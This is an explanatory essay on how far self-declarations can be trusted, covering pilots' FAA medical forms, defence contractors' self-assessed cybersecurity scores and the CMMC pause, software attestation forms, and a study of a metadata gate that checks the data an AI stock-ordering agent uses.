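In 2002 federal investigators found a private pilot who had drawn disability benefits for about 14 years while holding a medical certificate. The pilot had used one doctor to confirm good health for the FAA and another to diagnose a disabling disease for the Social Security Administration. Investigators then checked about 40,000 pilots in northern California against Social Security's records to find out whether others were doing the same.

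About 3,220 of the pilots received some kind of Social Security benefit, but according to GAO only 70 of them received disability benefits. Investigators pursued 48 pilots, and an FAA doctor concluded that none of them would have passed if the examiners had known about their conditions. Prosecutors charged 45 with making false statements, and all 45 pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. Two others had died, and prosecutors dropped the last case because of the pilot's severe mental incapacity.

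One of the 45 flew cargo for a regional airline while drawing benefits for schizophrenia. From 1991 to 2005, this pilot reported no history of mental illness to the FAA. Most of the others did not fly for a living. The inspector general's original memo, *Falsification of FAA Airman Medical Certificate Applications by Disability Recipients* (Mead, 2005), lists 28 holders of private certificates and seven students.

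The convictions prove falsification in 45 cases but do not show how common it was, because prosecutors could take on at most 50 cases and investigators chose the most serious. The comparison also could not identify sick pilots who drew no benefits. GAO repeated it nationally in 2008 and found that 1,246 of 394,985 certified pilots (0.3%) were receiving disability benefits. GAO did not investigate whether any of them had lied or had disqualifying conditions. The most common conditions were back, spinal and muscle problems, which can stop someone from working but do not necessarily make them unfit to fly by the FAA's standards.

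When a pilot's FAA health declaration conflicts with their disability file, either record could be wrong. The pilot may have told the FAA the truth and exaggerated an illness to get benefits. But the disability files contained doctors' evaluations and test results, so they were stronger evidence than another form filled out by the pilot would have been.

A 1987 audit of pilots with drug or alcohol convictions found that 71% to 76% had not disclosed them. If pilots without convictions never claimed to have one, a declaration of no conviction had a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 to 1.4. The FAA began checking pilots against the drivers' register partly in response to the audit.

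Routine checks of disability records proved harder to set up. One of the convicted pilots sued, and in August 2008 a federal court ruled that the agencies had violated the Privacy Act when they shared the pilot's information. The FAA instead planned to add a question about disability benefits to the form, with a warning that it might share the answers with other agencies.

### The veterans' benefits comparison

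A second large comparison became public in 2023. The Department of Veterans Affairs pays disability benefits to veterans, and its inspector general had compared the department's records with the FAA's list of veterans who were civilian pilots. According to FreightWaves, a transport news site, this work began in 2019 and found about 4,800 pilots with inconsistent records, about 600 of whom were qualified to fly for passenger airlines.

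These were suspected cases. NBAA (2023), a business aviation association, quotes the FAA as saying that under 1% of more than 600,000 pilots "may have" submitted incorrect or false information. By mid-June 2023 the FAA had resolved about 2,550 cases and told about 60 pilots (2.4% of the resolved cases) to stop flying until they had dealt with a disqualifying condition, according to RotorHub's *HAI calls for transparency and fairness in FAA pilot medical probe*. The share may have been higher among the remaining cases if the FAA settled the simplest ones first.

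Far fewer pilots faced criminal charges. Gulf News' *5,000 US pilots suspected of hiding major health issues*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, found at least 10 prosecutions since 2018 for hiding veterans' benefits from the FAA. Two of those cases came to light only after the pilots had crashed. According to officials cited in the article, some pilots left the field blank because doctors working for the FAA, who were responsible for checking it, advised them to.

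The published figures don't include the number of pilots who properly declared their veterans' benefits, so they can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. The form would have identified about half of the pilots with benefits if 5,000 had declared them properly, but only about a tenth if 500 had.

### Medicines found after fatal crashes

Blood and tissue samples from dead pilots provide a record that the pilots could not have altered. *Comparison of Pilot Medical History and Medications Found In Postmortem Specimens* (Canfield, Salazar and colleagues, 2006) compared the FAA's laboratory results for 4,143 pilots who died between 1993 and 2003 with what those pilots had declared. The comparison covered three kinds of medicine that treat conditions that can quickly incapacitate a pilot. The last column of the table assumes that pilots without a condition never declare one.

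| Medicine found | Pilots | Had declared a related condition | Had declared the medicine | Likelihood ratio of declaring no condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the heart or circulation | 149 | 69 (46%) | 29 (19%) | 1.9 |
| Psychotropic | 223 | 14 (6%) | 1 (0.4%) | 1.1 |
| Neurological | 15 | 1 (7%) | 0 | 1.1 |

All these pilots filled in the same form and risked the same penalties for lying, but they were much more likely to declare a heart condition than a psychological one. Canfield and colleagues note that the FAA granted proportionately fewer special issuances for psychological and neurological conditions, and suggest that pilots may have hidden these conditions to keep flying.

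The consequences of a "yes" may not explain the whole difference. An examiner who measures blood pressure may discover an undeclared heart problem, so pilots have less reason to hide one. Pilots may also be more ashamed of depression than of heart problems. Some of the psychotropic drugs also treat insomnia or pain, so not every pilot who took one had a psychological condition to declare. Some pilots may have started treatment after their last application, and emergency workers may have given some of the drugs after the crash.

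A later study by Charles DeJohn and colleagues, which the Flight Safety Foundation summarises, covered pilots killed between 2009 and 2014. Of those taking heart or circulation medicines, 66% had declared them, compared with 4% of those on psychological medicines and none of those on neurological ones. Pilots with a special issuance were about three times as likely to have reported their medicines truthfully. Candid pilots are more likely to need a special issuance, but DeJohn and colleagues also suggest that having one encourages honesty, because the FAA then receives regular reports on the pilot's condition.

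Pilots may be less likely to declare a drug if the FAA restricts its use. They declared aspirin, which the FAA does not restrict, more often than any other medicine. The laboratory found diphenhydramine, a sedating ingredient of allergy medicines, in 7.8% of the dead pilots, and none of those pilots had declared it. Pilots are supposed to wait 60 hours after taking it before they fly. But people buy it without a prescription for short-lived complaints, so many of these pilots probably had no reason to mention it when they filled in the form months earlier.

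### What pilots admit in surveys

Surveys can reach pilots who have neither crashed nor claimed benefits. The largest US survey, which William Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022, included 3,765 pilots. Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* reports that 26.8% had misrepresented or withheld information in their health care because they feared losing their certificate, and that 7% had not disclosed a prescription medicine. In all, 56% had withheld information, hidden a prescription, sought medical advice informally, or flown with a new symptom that they thought a doctor should evaluate.

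The 26.8% is a share of all the pilots, including those who never had anything to withhold. If only half of the pilots had something to withhold, more than half of that group withheld it. The figure also covers each pilot's whole history, so it does not mean a quarter of current forms are false.

Hoffman's team found participants through social media advertisements and US Air Force clinics. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* describes the sample as non-probabilistic, so the results may not represent US pilots as a whole. The rates could be too high if pilots who had struggled with the FAA were more eager to take part, or too low if others were unwilling to admit to a federal offence even in a survey.

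Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 66% of paid civilian pilots had avoided care in at least one of the four ways, compared with 44% of unpaid ones. This fits the idea that people hide more when they have more to lose, but paid pilots also have medical examinations more often, so they have more occasions to hide something.

A comparison with cabin crew suggests that the medical certificate only partly explains why pilots avoid care. US flight attendants do not need an FAA medical certificate, but *US flight attendant healthcare avoidance behavior* (2026) found that 66% of 2,553 flight attendants reported avoiding care. This was a higher rate than among Hoffman's pilots, even after adjusting for age and sex. Flight attendants may have other reasons to avoid doctors, such as cost or irregular hours, and pilots may share some of them.

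### Staying away from the doctor

The form asks about diagnoses, medicines and appointments, so a pilot can avoid most of the difficult questions by never seeking help. A pilot who has slept badly and felt hopeless for months, but has not seen a doctor, has no diagnosis or prescription to report and can answer "no" without feeling dishonest. The office worker who avoids opening the lawyers' list can do the same. In an earlier survey of 613 pilots, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, 60.2% said they had delayed or gone without care because of concerns about their status as a pilot.

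The form fails to detect these pilots' conditions and also does harm. A pilot who would have recovered with treatment instead flies with symptoms, and the FAA does not know. The FAA says that most mental health conditions do not disqualify a pilot if they are treated.

Stricter cross-checks could make this worse by discouraging pilots from getting treatment. In an invented example, 100 pilots develop depression. Ten declare it, 30 get treatment in secret, and 60 never see a doctor. The FAA then starts checking pharmacy records, so the 30 go without treatment. The check finds nobody, which looks like evidence that pilots are honest, but 90 are now flying with untreated depression instead of 60. Disability files and toxicology tests also reveal only pilots who have sought treatment or benefits.

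### Why the FAA keeps consequences

A regulator that learns a pilot is dangerously ill has to act on that information. In January 2004 a retired airline pilot lost control of a private aircraft off the California coast and died. Six months earlier the pilot had reported no notable medical history and no prescription medicine to the FAA, but medical records showed severe heart disease and dementia. An honest declaration would have prevented the crash only if the FAA had then stopped the pilot from flying.

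Such accidents are a small share of the total. Scovel's office searched 11 years of accident records and attributed 128 of 22,927 accidents to pilots' medical problems other than substance abuse. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that unreported health issues contributed to 5% of fatal US accidents in general aviation (mostly private flying) in 2015, and calls this a minimum. The two figures are hard to compare because the second covers only fatal accidents.

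The FAA can forgive pilots for false declarations without relaxing its medical standards. In 2007 Scovel proposed a grace period in which pilots could correct earlier forms without fines or similar penalties. The FAA would still have evaluated every condition they disclosed, and pilots it found unfit could have lost their certificates. The grace period would have helped a pilot who regretted omitting a minor condition. It would have offered little to one who had lied in order to keep flying, because disclosing the condition would still have ended that pilot's career.

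### Making an honest answer less costly

The clearest evidence that leniency can increase disclosure comes from the late 1980s, when the FAA offered a similar grace period for undisclosed drug and alcohol convictions. More than 11,000 pilots came forward. But an old conviction does not necessarily make a pilot unfit to fly. The FAA was also moving towards checking driving records around the same time, so some pilots may have confessed because they expected to be caught.

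In 2023, the FAA let the veterans reconcile their records, but this fell short of the amnesties offered in past investigations, according to Vertical Aviation International's *VA Disability Probe Snags Military Veteran Pilots*. Pilots still faced possible revocation or prosecution, and some could expect to be grounded for months.

Another approach is to let more pilots with treated conditions fly. In 2010 the FAA began granting special issuances to pilots who took one of four approved antidepressants for mild to moderate depression. Among dead pilots who had been on psychological medicines, 0.4% had declared them in the study that ended in 2003, and still only 4% in the one that began in 2009. Declarations of heart medicines, which the antidepressant rule did not affect, also rose, from 19% to 66%, so the increase for psychological medicines may reflect differences in method or a general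 change in reporting.

In late 2023 an off-duty airline pilot was charged with trying to shut down a jet's engines in flight, and told police about having a nervous breakdown. That winter the FAA convened an advisory committee on pilots' mental health, whose 2024 report recommended letting pilots disclose mental health conditions and treatment without being punished. The FAA has since given medical examiners more authority over some mental health renewals, so fewer of those cases should have to wait for FAA staff.

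The House passed a mental health bill for aviation in September 2025, and the Senate unanimously passed an amended version on 24 September 2026. According to *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill* (Ryan, 2026), the Senate version would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules and two years to adopt the committee's applicable recommendations or explain to Congress why it had not. The FAA would also have to review regularly whether it could accept more medicines and let specially trained examiners decide more cases. The amended bill needed another vote in the House before it could become law.

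Nobody appears to have published a count of disclosures before and after the recent FAA changes. Surveys of pilots' intentions suggest that disclosures could increase. Of the 1,220 pilots surveyed in *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, and 54.0% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career. No regulator could give every pilot that guarantee, and people don't always do what they say in surveys they would do.

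Even a successful reform could discourage disclosure if the FAA could not handle the extra cases. The Office of Special Counsel's *Whistleblower Disclosure Highlights FAA Medical Certification Backlogs and Airspace Safety Concerns* (2026) reports an FAA medical officer's allegation that understaffing had caused a large backlog and that the delays deterred pilots from disclosing illnesses and medicines. The Senate bill would authorise up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to train more examiners, expand the FAA's capacity for medical reviews and reduce the backlog of special issuances.

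## Security questionnaires and supplier self-assessment

A pilot filling in a medical form describes their own health, but when a company applies to hold another organisation's data, the person filling in the form often has to ask colleagues for the facts, or guess. A supplier that admits a weakness also usually risks only one sale, whereas pilots may conceal an illness to keep their careers.

Suppose a hospital wants an outside company to run its payroll, which means handing over the bank details of every employee.

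1. The hospital's security team sends the supplier a spreadsheet of 200 questions, such as "Do you encrypt stored customer data?" and "Do all staff log in with a second factor?"
2. The supplier's account manager, who wants to close the sale this month, fills in most of it and sends a few questions to the engineers.
3. An analyst at the hospital looks for "no" answers and blanks, and asks about those.
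4. If the explanations seem reasonable, the hospital signs the contract and sends the data.

The analyst has no access to the supplier's systems and may have thirty other suppliers to review. The analyst asks more questions only after a "no", so the account manager learns that answering "yes" saves time.

Large suppliers get hundreds of security questionnaires, and many keep a library of approved answers to paste in. An engineer may have written the answer about encryption two years ago. If the company has since added an unencrypted reporting database, that answer is now false, and every new customer still receives it. A developer causes the same problem by labelling a tool and later changing its code without updating the label.

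Suppliers now also use language models to draft the answers, usually from the library and the company's written policies. Policies set out what staff should do, but a model can easily turn "all customer data must be encrypted" into "we encrypt all customer data", even though nobody has checked a database. Analysts could once take a long, specific answer as a sign that somebody had spent time on the question, but a model can write one in seconds.

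There is little independent evidence on how often these answers are true. Much of what is published comes from companies that sell security ratings or software for answering questionnaires, and it mostly reports opinions. The US Defense Department offers better evidence because its suppliers must score themselves against a published standard, and government auditors have inspected some of those suppliers.

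### A score out of 110

The standard, NIST SP 800-171, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. It lists 110 requirements for protecting "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says contractors holding such information have had to follow the standard since 2017.

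A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts points for each requirement it does not meet. Forty-four requirements are worth up to 5 points each, 14 are worth 3, and 51 are worth 1. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because an assessor cannot score a contractor without one. A contractor that had a plan but met no other requirement would score −203. Only two requirements, on second-factor logins and encryption, allow partial credit. The contractor enters its score in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System.

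The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) sets out three ways to arrive at the score.

| Assessment | Who does it | What they examine | Confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Its own security plan | Low |
| Medium | Government staff | The contractor's documents and explanations | Medium |
| High | Government staff | The documents, plus evidence that the safeguards work | High |

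The method assigns "low" confidence to the basic assessment "because it is a self-generated score". It also lets contractors base the score on their own security plans. If a plan describes safeguards that nobody installed, a contractor who reads it carefully will still give a high score.

For several years the department required a score but set no minimum, so a contractor that honestly reported 40 could still win work. Under rules that began to take effect in November 2025, many contracts require 110 points, or at least 88 and a plan to fix the remaining gaps within 180 days. A contractor that honestly reports 40 can now lose work, so scores submitted under the old rules may be a poor guide to how candid contractors will be under the new ones.

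### What auditors found

The Department of Defense (DoD) does not appear to have published contractors' own scores beside the scores its assessors later gave them. Its inspector general's audits are the closest official substitute. For a 2019 audit, the inspector general chose 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and assessed the security of nine. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) summarises the audit as finding that contractors did not consistently implement the security requirements.

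According to CSIS, a second audit of ten research contractors found that all ten were violating the standard. One had no plan for responding to a security incident. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) blamed the government's contracting officers, who had not verified whether contractors complied.

Every contractor with one of these contracts had accepted the security clause, whether or not it met the requirements, so among these contractors a signature was no evidence of compliance.

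The audits are weaker evidence about whether the self-reported scores were accurate, because a contractor can fail to meet the standard and still report every failure. The samples were also small, and the 2019 one was not random. Even if the ten research contractors had been chosen at random, all ten failing would be compatible with about a quarter of all such contractors complying.

Industry figures are consistent with this but less reliable. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* reports assessments from 2019 in which no company met every requirement and companies met 39% on average. In a more recent survey reported by MeriTalk, a government technology publication, 96% of contractors were confident that their score would survive a review, but only 60% said they had a current score in the database.

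Another survey, reported by MeriTalk, comes closer to testing that confidence. Of the contractors that had paid for an outside assessment, 63% said they had passed at the first attempt. Companies are unlikely to book an assessment they expect to fail, and 97% of these contractors had hired outside help to prepare. More than a third of apparently confident companies were therefore wrong about at least one thing. Contractors that volunteered early were probably better prepared than the rest. But the survey relies on the contractors' own accounts, and a failed first attempt may involve only a few requirements.

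### Outside certification and its suspension

In 2019 the department announced a programme intended, in the words of the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), to "move away from a 'self-attestation' model of security". CMMC added few new safeguards for most companies. It mainly changed who checks the existing ones. After complaints about cost and complexity, the department simplified it to three levels:

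- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. The company assesses itself every year against 15 requirements.
- **Level 2** covers controlled unclassified information and the 110 requirements. Some companies may assess themselves every three years, but those holding defence-related information would need an outside assessor.
- **Level 3** covers the most critical information. It adds 24 requirements, and government staff do the assessment.

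A senior official at the company also has to affirm each year that it still complies.

The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. The second, due a year later, would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts. Assessors would have read the company's policies and technical records, interviewed its employees and tested some of its safeguards. On 13 July 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase. The department says the programme, which was created to replace self-attestation, may currently require only self-assessments, at Levels 1 and 2, while government staff inspect selected contractors.

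The Pentagon's stated reason for pausing its cyber certification programme was the burden on small companies, which make up about three quarters of the industry. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes a department memo that calls the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly. CSIS reports the Pentagon's estimate that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at Level 2, of which only about $31,000 would go to the assessors and the rest to the company's own preparation and paperwork. The Small Business Administration puts the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000, including new equipment and staff.

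The larger figure is a weak argument against outside assessment, because much of it is the cost of safeguards that contractors should already have. A company that declared a score of 110 and then says it cannot afford to meet the standard casts doubt on its own declaration. But some of these costs recur every year even for companies that comply, and CSIS notes that large contractors have been demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors that don't currently need access to the sensitive information.

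There were also too few assessors. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, for an industry of about 200,000 companies. If a quarter of those companies needed an assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete about 180 assessments a year. GAO criticised the department for not planning for a shortage and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose.

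The reliability of an outside assessment depends on the assessor. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) describes an inspector general's audit which found that the department had not properly ensured that assessment organisations met all the requirements before authorising them. Contractors also choose and pay their assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient. A certificate lasts three years, during which a company can change its network many times. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made a similar objection to one-off assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

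The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, told the department that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that self-assessment has already failed. The audits are better evidence that self-assessment has failed than that third-party verification has no substitute. Government spot checks are another form of verification, and random checks can influence even contractors who are never checked.

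The department asked companies for their views, and more than half of those that responded supported the suspension. One question, reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy, was whether self-assessments had improved a company's security or were "performed only for compliance purposes". In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, these included a possible restart of the second phase in a narrower form, but the department had approved none of them.

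### Lawsuits over false answers

Until outside assessment returns, the main threat to a contractor with a false score is the False Claims Act. Under this law, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

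MORSE Corp, a contractor to the Army and the Air Force, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the real score was −142. MORSE left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company settled for $4.6 million in 2025, and an employee who had reported the company received $851,000, according to DTC Today's *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression*.

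A score of 104 means that between two and six requirements are missing. A score of −142 means that a company has lost 252 points, which takes at least 56 missing requirements even if they are the most heavily weighted ones. MORSE may have believed the first score when it submitted it, but it could not have still believed it after July 2022. If the 2021 score was an honest mistake, a penalty could not have affected it, but it could have given MORSE a reason to correct the score eleven months sooner.

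In 2025, Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 to settle a similar case without admitting liability. The government alleged that it had submitted a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, while the laboratory doing the defence work lacked basic protections. The alleged score resembles the empty ledger because it did not describe what it was supposed to.

Neither case depended on a theft of data. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out that the liability comes from the false certification itself. Ramish and Prince, lawyers for government contractors, argue that the suspension may increase this risk, because without an outside certificate a contractor's own statements will get more scrutiny.

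Insurers can cancel a policy over a false answer without proving that the applicant lied. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told Travelers in its 2022 application for cyber insurance that it required a second login factor for access to its systems. Hackers attacked the company with ransomware that May. Travelers concluded that the company had used the second factor only on its firewall and not on its servers. Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy, and in August the company agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed.

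Under Illinois law, an insurer can cancel a policy over an innocent misstatement if it affected the decision to offer cover. That gives a careful applicant a reason to check the servers before signing. But the insurer in this case compared the answer with the facts only after the attack, when the answer could no longer prevent any harm. Customers who give false answers but never make a claim may pay premiums for years without learning that their policies are worth little.

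### When a false answer pays

A supplier that cares only about money will gain from a false answer when

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is what the false answer earns or saves, *p* is the chance of detection, and *L* is the total penalty after detection. Dividing *G* by *L* gives the chance of detection at which lying stops paying.

Suppose a contractor can save $400,000 by claiming safeguards it has not installed. The table uses three real settlements as possible penalties. The third is the $11.25 million that Health Net Federal Services paid in 2025 over false security certifications.

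| Penalty | Lying stops paying when the chance of detection reaches | Expected penalty if the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $875,000 | 46% | $8,750 |
| $4.6 million | 8.7% | $46,000 |
| $11.25 million | 3.6% | $112,500 |

Nobody knows the chance of detection, but it is probably low. Ancitus, a compliance company, counts nine cybersecurity cases under the False Claims Act in the 2025 fiscal year, worth $52 million in total. If 10,000 contractors had seriously false scores, and all nine cases came from that group, each contractor would have a 0.09% chance of being caught in a year, or about 0.5% over six years. With a penalty of $4.6 million, the expected cost of lying would be about $25,000, a sixteenth of the saving. To deter this contractor through the penalty alone, the government would have to raise it to about $74 million, and many small companies would go bankrupt before paying that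 in full.

With inspections, a much lower penalty can outweigh the saving from a false score. If the government inspected a random 5% of contractors each year, a contractor would have a 14% chance of an inspection within three years. If an inspection always exposed a false score and led to a $4.6 million penalty, the expected cost of a false score would rise to about $656,000, well above the $400,000 saving.

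The formula makes lying look more attractive than it usually is. It leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and the damage from a break-in, and it doesn't account for the many managers who would not lie for $400,000. An official who signs the annual affirmation may also fear personal consequences more than the company fears a settlement. Employees see things that inspectors don't, so a company whose security staff have objected in writing faces a much higher risk than average. The $851,000 reward in the MORSE case, 18.5% of the settlement, gives such employees a reason to come forward.

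Settlements also vary with contract size. Lazarus Alliance's *SPRS and Meeting CMMC Requirements with Self-Assessment*, another vendor's article, describes a theory of liability that puts a contract's entire value at stake. The table may therefore understate the risk for a contractor with large contracts and overstate it for one with a single small contract.

### Contractors who believe their own score

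A contractor that thinks its answer is true does not weigh the penalty for a false one. Raising *L* therefore changes nothing, and raising *p* helps only when an inspector arrives and finds the problem.

Many contractors seem to have been in this position. *Reality Check* cites an industry association survey in which about 45% of respondents had not read the standard. PubKGroup's *Small Contractors Struggle to Meet Cybersecurity Standards, Pentagon Finds* summarises a Defense Department study that found even larger contractors were doing less well than they thought. Both date from before contractors had to submit scores, and more of them have probably read the standard since. But a contractor can read a requirement and still misjudge whether an old server in a branch office meets it.

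Ignorance limits the likelihood ratio here, as it does for a completeness flag. If 60 of every 100 noncompliant contractors believe they comply, the ratio for a declaration of compliance cannot exceed about 1.7, however severe the penalty for a false declaration.

The False Claims Act covers some of this group. Its definition of "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager who avoids asking the engineers or signs without reading can be liable. This gives careless contractors a reason to check. The Act does not cover contractors that check carefully but misunderstand what they find. They need clearer instructions or an assessor who knows the standard.

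### The software attestation form

The US government also tried having companies declare how they write software. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a software company, and used it to enter the networks of several agencies. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use software only from producers that attested to secure development practices, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a common form for these attestations in March 2024.

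The producer's chief executive, or someone authorized to act for the company, signed the form, attesting that the producer built its software in a protected environment, made a good-faith effort to secure the source code and components it used, kept records of where they came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. A producer could submit a report from an approved outside assessor instead of the signature. A producer that could not attest to everything had to explain the gaps and how it would close them.

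Buyers cannot easily test most of these claims. An agency can scan a finished program for known flaws, but it cannot tell from the program who had access to the computers that built it. In January 2025 the Biden administration ordered steps towards having producers send supporting evidence with their attestations, for the cybersecurity agency to check. The Trump administration removed those provisions in June, leaving the attestations largely unchecked.

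In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement. It said that the policy had imposed burdensome and unproven procedures that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also objected that one method could not suit every agency, and that the policy had ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still use the form.

"Unproven" is a fair description, because the government does not appear to have published any comparison of signed forms with producers' actual practices. Without one, nobody can say how much a signature changed the odds that a producer worked securely. It is less clear that the form was burdensome. A producer that already followed the practices could fill it in quickly, and a company that found it expensive may have been paying to adopt the practices, as with many of the costs blamed on CMMC.

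The main argument for keeping the form is that it led producers to check their claims before signing. An executive who may be personally responsible for a false statement to the government has a reason to ask the engineers whether it is true, which an account manager filling in a spreadsheet usually lacks. The form also gave prosecutors a specific statement to use if a producer lied. But these benefits depend on some chance of detection, and an agency without access to a producer's systems would rarely discover a false statement unless an employee reported it or a break-in exposed it.

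With a common form, software producers also didn't have to answer the same questions differently for each agency. If agencies now write their own forms, a large software company may again face dozens of questionnaires and have more reason to answer them from a library of prewritten answers.

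## Gates that check the record instead of asking

A company that runs its own AI agent normally controls the databases the agent uses, unlike an agency buying software from a supplier. The company's gate can therefore look up many facts there without asking anyone. The Boston hospital's order form could likewise have taken the D-dimer value from the laboratory's file. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) tested a gate of this kind on an agent that orders stock.

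### A price that is out of date

The agent had to decide how much of a product to buy for one selling period before it knew demand. Buying too much leaves unsold stock and buying too little loses sales, so the best quantity depends on what each unit costs. In the textbook version of the problem, where unsold units are worthless, a shop should stock enough to meet demand with probability (*p* − *c*) ÷ *p*, where *p* is the selling price and *c* is the purchase price. Suppose *p* is $10 and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 units. The shop should order 600 units at a purchase price of $4, but only 400 at $6. If the supplier raises the price from $4 to $6 and the agent reads the old price, it will order 200 units too many.

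Besanson planted faults in the agent's data, such as a price that was 120 days old. The price looked like any other because its age showed only in the metadata, the information stored about a record, such as its date, source and version. The agent received the price without the metadata.

Besanson measured the damage by comparing the agent's order with the one it placed when given the true price, under the same simulated demand. An order counted as materially wrong if the fault raised its cost by at least 0.5%. Besanson tested four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5, whose running costs spanned a roughly fifteenfold range. Haiku placed a materially wrong order because of the fault in 60% of affected episodes and Fable in 62%, a difference well within chance. No model flagged a problem with the data in any episode. These percentages pool stale prices with three other kinds of fault that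 Besanson had classed as visible only in the metadata.

The models could not have detected the price's age, because nothing they received revealed it. The experiment shows that a stronger model does not make up for missing information, but it can't show whether these models would have taken a date into account if given one. Their instructions explained how to calculate an order and did not mention data quality. In a pilot, Sonnet 5 without the ordering rule barely responded to the price, so a stale price never led to a materially different order, though its orders were poor anyway. With the rule, 42% of stale prices led to materially wrong orders.

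### What the gate caught

Besanson's gate reads the metadata just before the agent places the order and applies six kinds of fixed rule, such as a maximum age for a price. If a record breaks a rule, the gate can block the order, send it to a person, or replace the faulty value with a trusted one from a separate store. It never changes the original record. Besanson used 100 faulty episodes of each kind to compare the gate with a checker that read the same records without their metadata.

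| Fault | Caught by the checker | Caught by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | 0% | 100% |
| Changed data format | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Superseded record | 100% | 100% |
| Contradiction between two sources | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate supplier records with conflicting terms | 0% | 0% |
| Silent change of unit | 0% | 0% |
| Plausible outlier | 0% | 0% |

The gate had no rule for the last three. For example, it did not compare supplier records filed under different identifiers, and it would have passed a price that switched from per item to per box of twelve.

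Besanson registered four predictions before the experiments. Only the first, that agents would act on the bad prices without expressing doubt, was correct. The second was that the gate and the checker would do equally well on faults visible in the data, and that the gate would do much better on the rest. But the checker missed changed formats, which were supposed to be visible. It caught superseded records, which were supposed to be invisible, because the current record was also present and contradicted the old one.

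The third prediction was that the gate would outperform the checker, a simple warning, and cleaning the data in advance. The comparison with cleaning was hardly fair, because that method had access to the true values. The gate caught twice as many faults as the checker (62% versus 31%), but the average loss per faulty episode was $294 with the gate and $311 with the checker, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely.

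The fourth prediction was that the gate would recover at least 80% of the money lost to the faults. It recovered none (the estimate was −4%). Silent unit changes accounted for 83% of the recoverable loss, and the gate caught none of them. Excluding those changes, recovery would have been 62%. For stale prices alone, the gate cut the average loss from $134 to about zero, although the margin of error on the $134 included zero. A company writing rules for such a gate should start with the faults that cost it most, which may not be the easiest to detect.

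### An upper limit on wrong actions

Besanson also derives an upper limit on the share of actions that go materially wrong:

without the gate: at most *ερ*

with the gate: at most *ερ*(1 − *ds*)

Here *ε* is the share of actions that rest on faulty data, *ρ* is the highest chance that a fault leads to a wrong action, *d* is the chance that the gate detects a fault, and *s* is the chance that it repairs a fault it has detected. The gate therefore removes a fault with probability *ds*.

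Suppose 10% of orders are based on faulty data, 60% of faults lead to a wrong order, and the gate detects half of the faults and repairs 90% of those. Without the gate, the limit is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. With it, *ds* is 0.50 × 0.90, or 0.45, and the limit falls to 6% × 0.55, or 3.3%. Repairing every detected fault would lower the limit only to 3%, while detecting 90% of faults and still repairing 90% of those would lower it to 1.1%. The 50% detection rate is realistic for Besanson's gate, which caught two of the four kinds of fault classed as visible only in the metadata.

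The calculation assumes that all faults are equally likely to lead to a wrong order. Suppose instead that the half of faults the gate detects lead to a wrong order 20% of the time, and the half it misses always do. The average is still 60%, but the gate now lowers the share of wrong orders only from 6% to 5.1%. The formula remains valid if *ρ* is set to the highest rate, 100%, but the limits are then 10% without the gate and 5.5% with it. These limits also don't account for how much each wrong order costs.

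### Who writes the metadata

A gate that reads metadata relies on whoever wrote the metadata. *Data Facts* (Gao, Gorskikh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every dataset carry the time of its last update and a validity period, so that agents can reject it once that period has passed. In the paper's test, this check cut wrong decisions caused by stale data from 37.6% to 8.8%. The remaining errors came from data that had changed before it expired.

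However, the check still relies on declarations, because the producer of the data declares both values. A producer that declares a week's validity for prices that change every hour will pass, as will one that updates the timestamp but not the prices. The producer usually has less to gain from any one request than the requester does, so it is less likely to game the check, but this doesn't prevent carelessness.

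When Besanson deliberately damaged the metadata, the gate's detection rate on the faults it was meant to cover fell from 83% to 67%. Detection fell most for stale records, because the gate could not date them without timestamps. A gate can reject a record that has no timestamp, but it cannot detect a false timestamp from the record alone.

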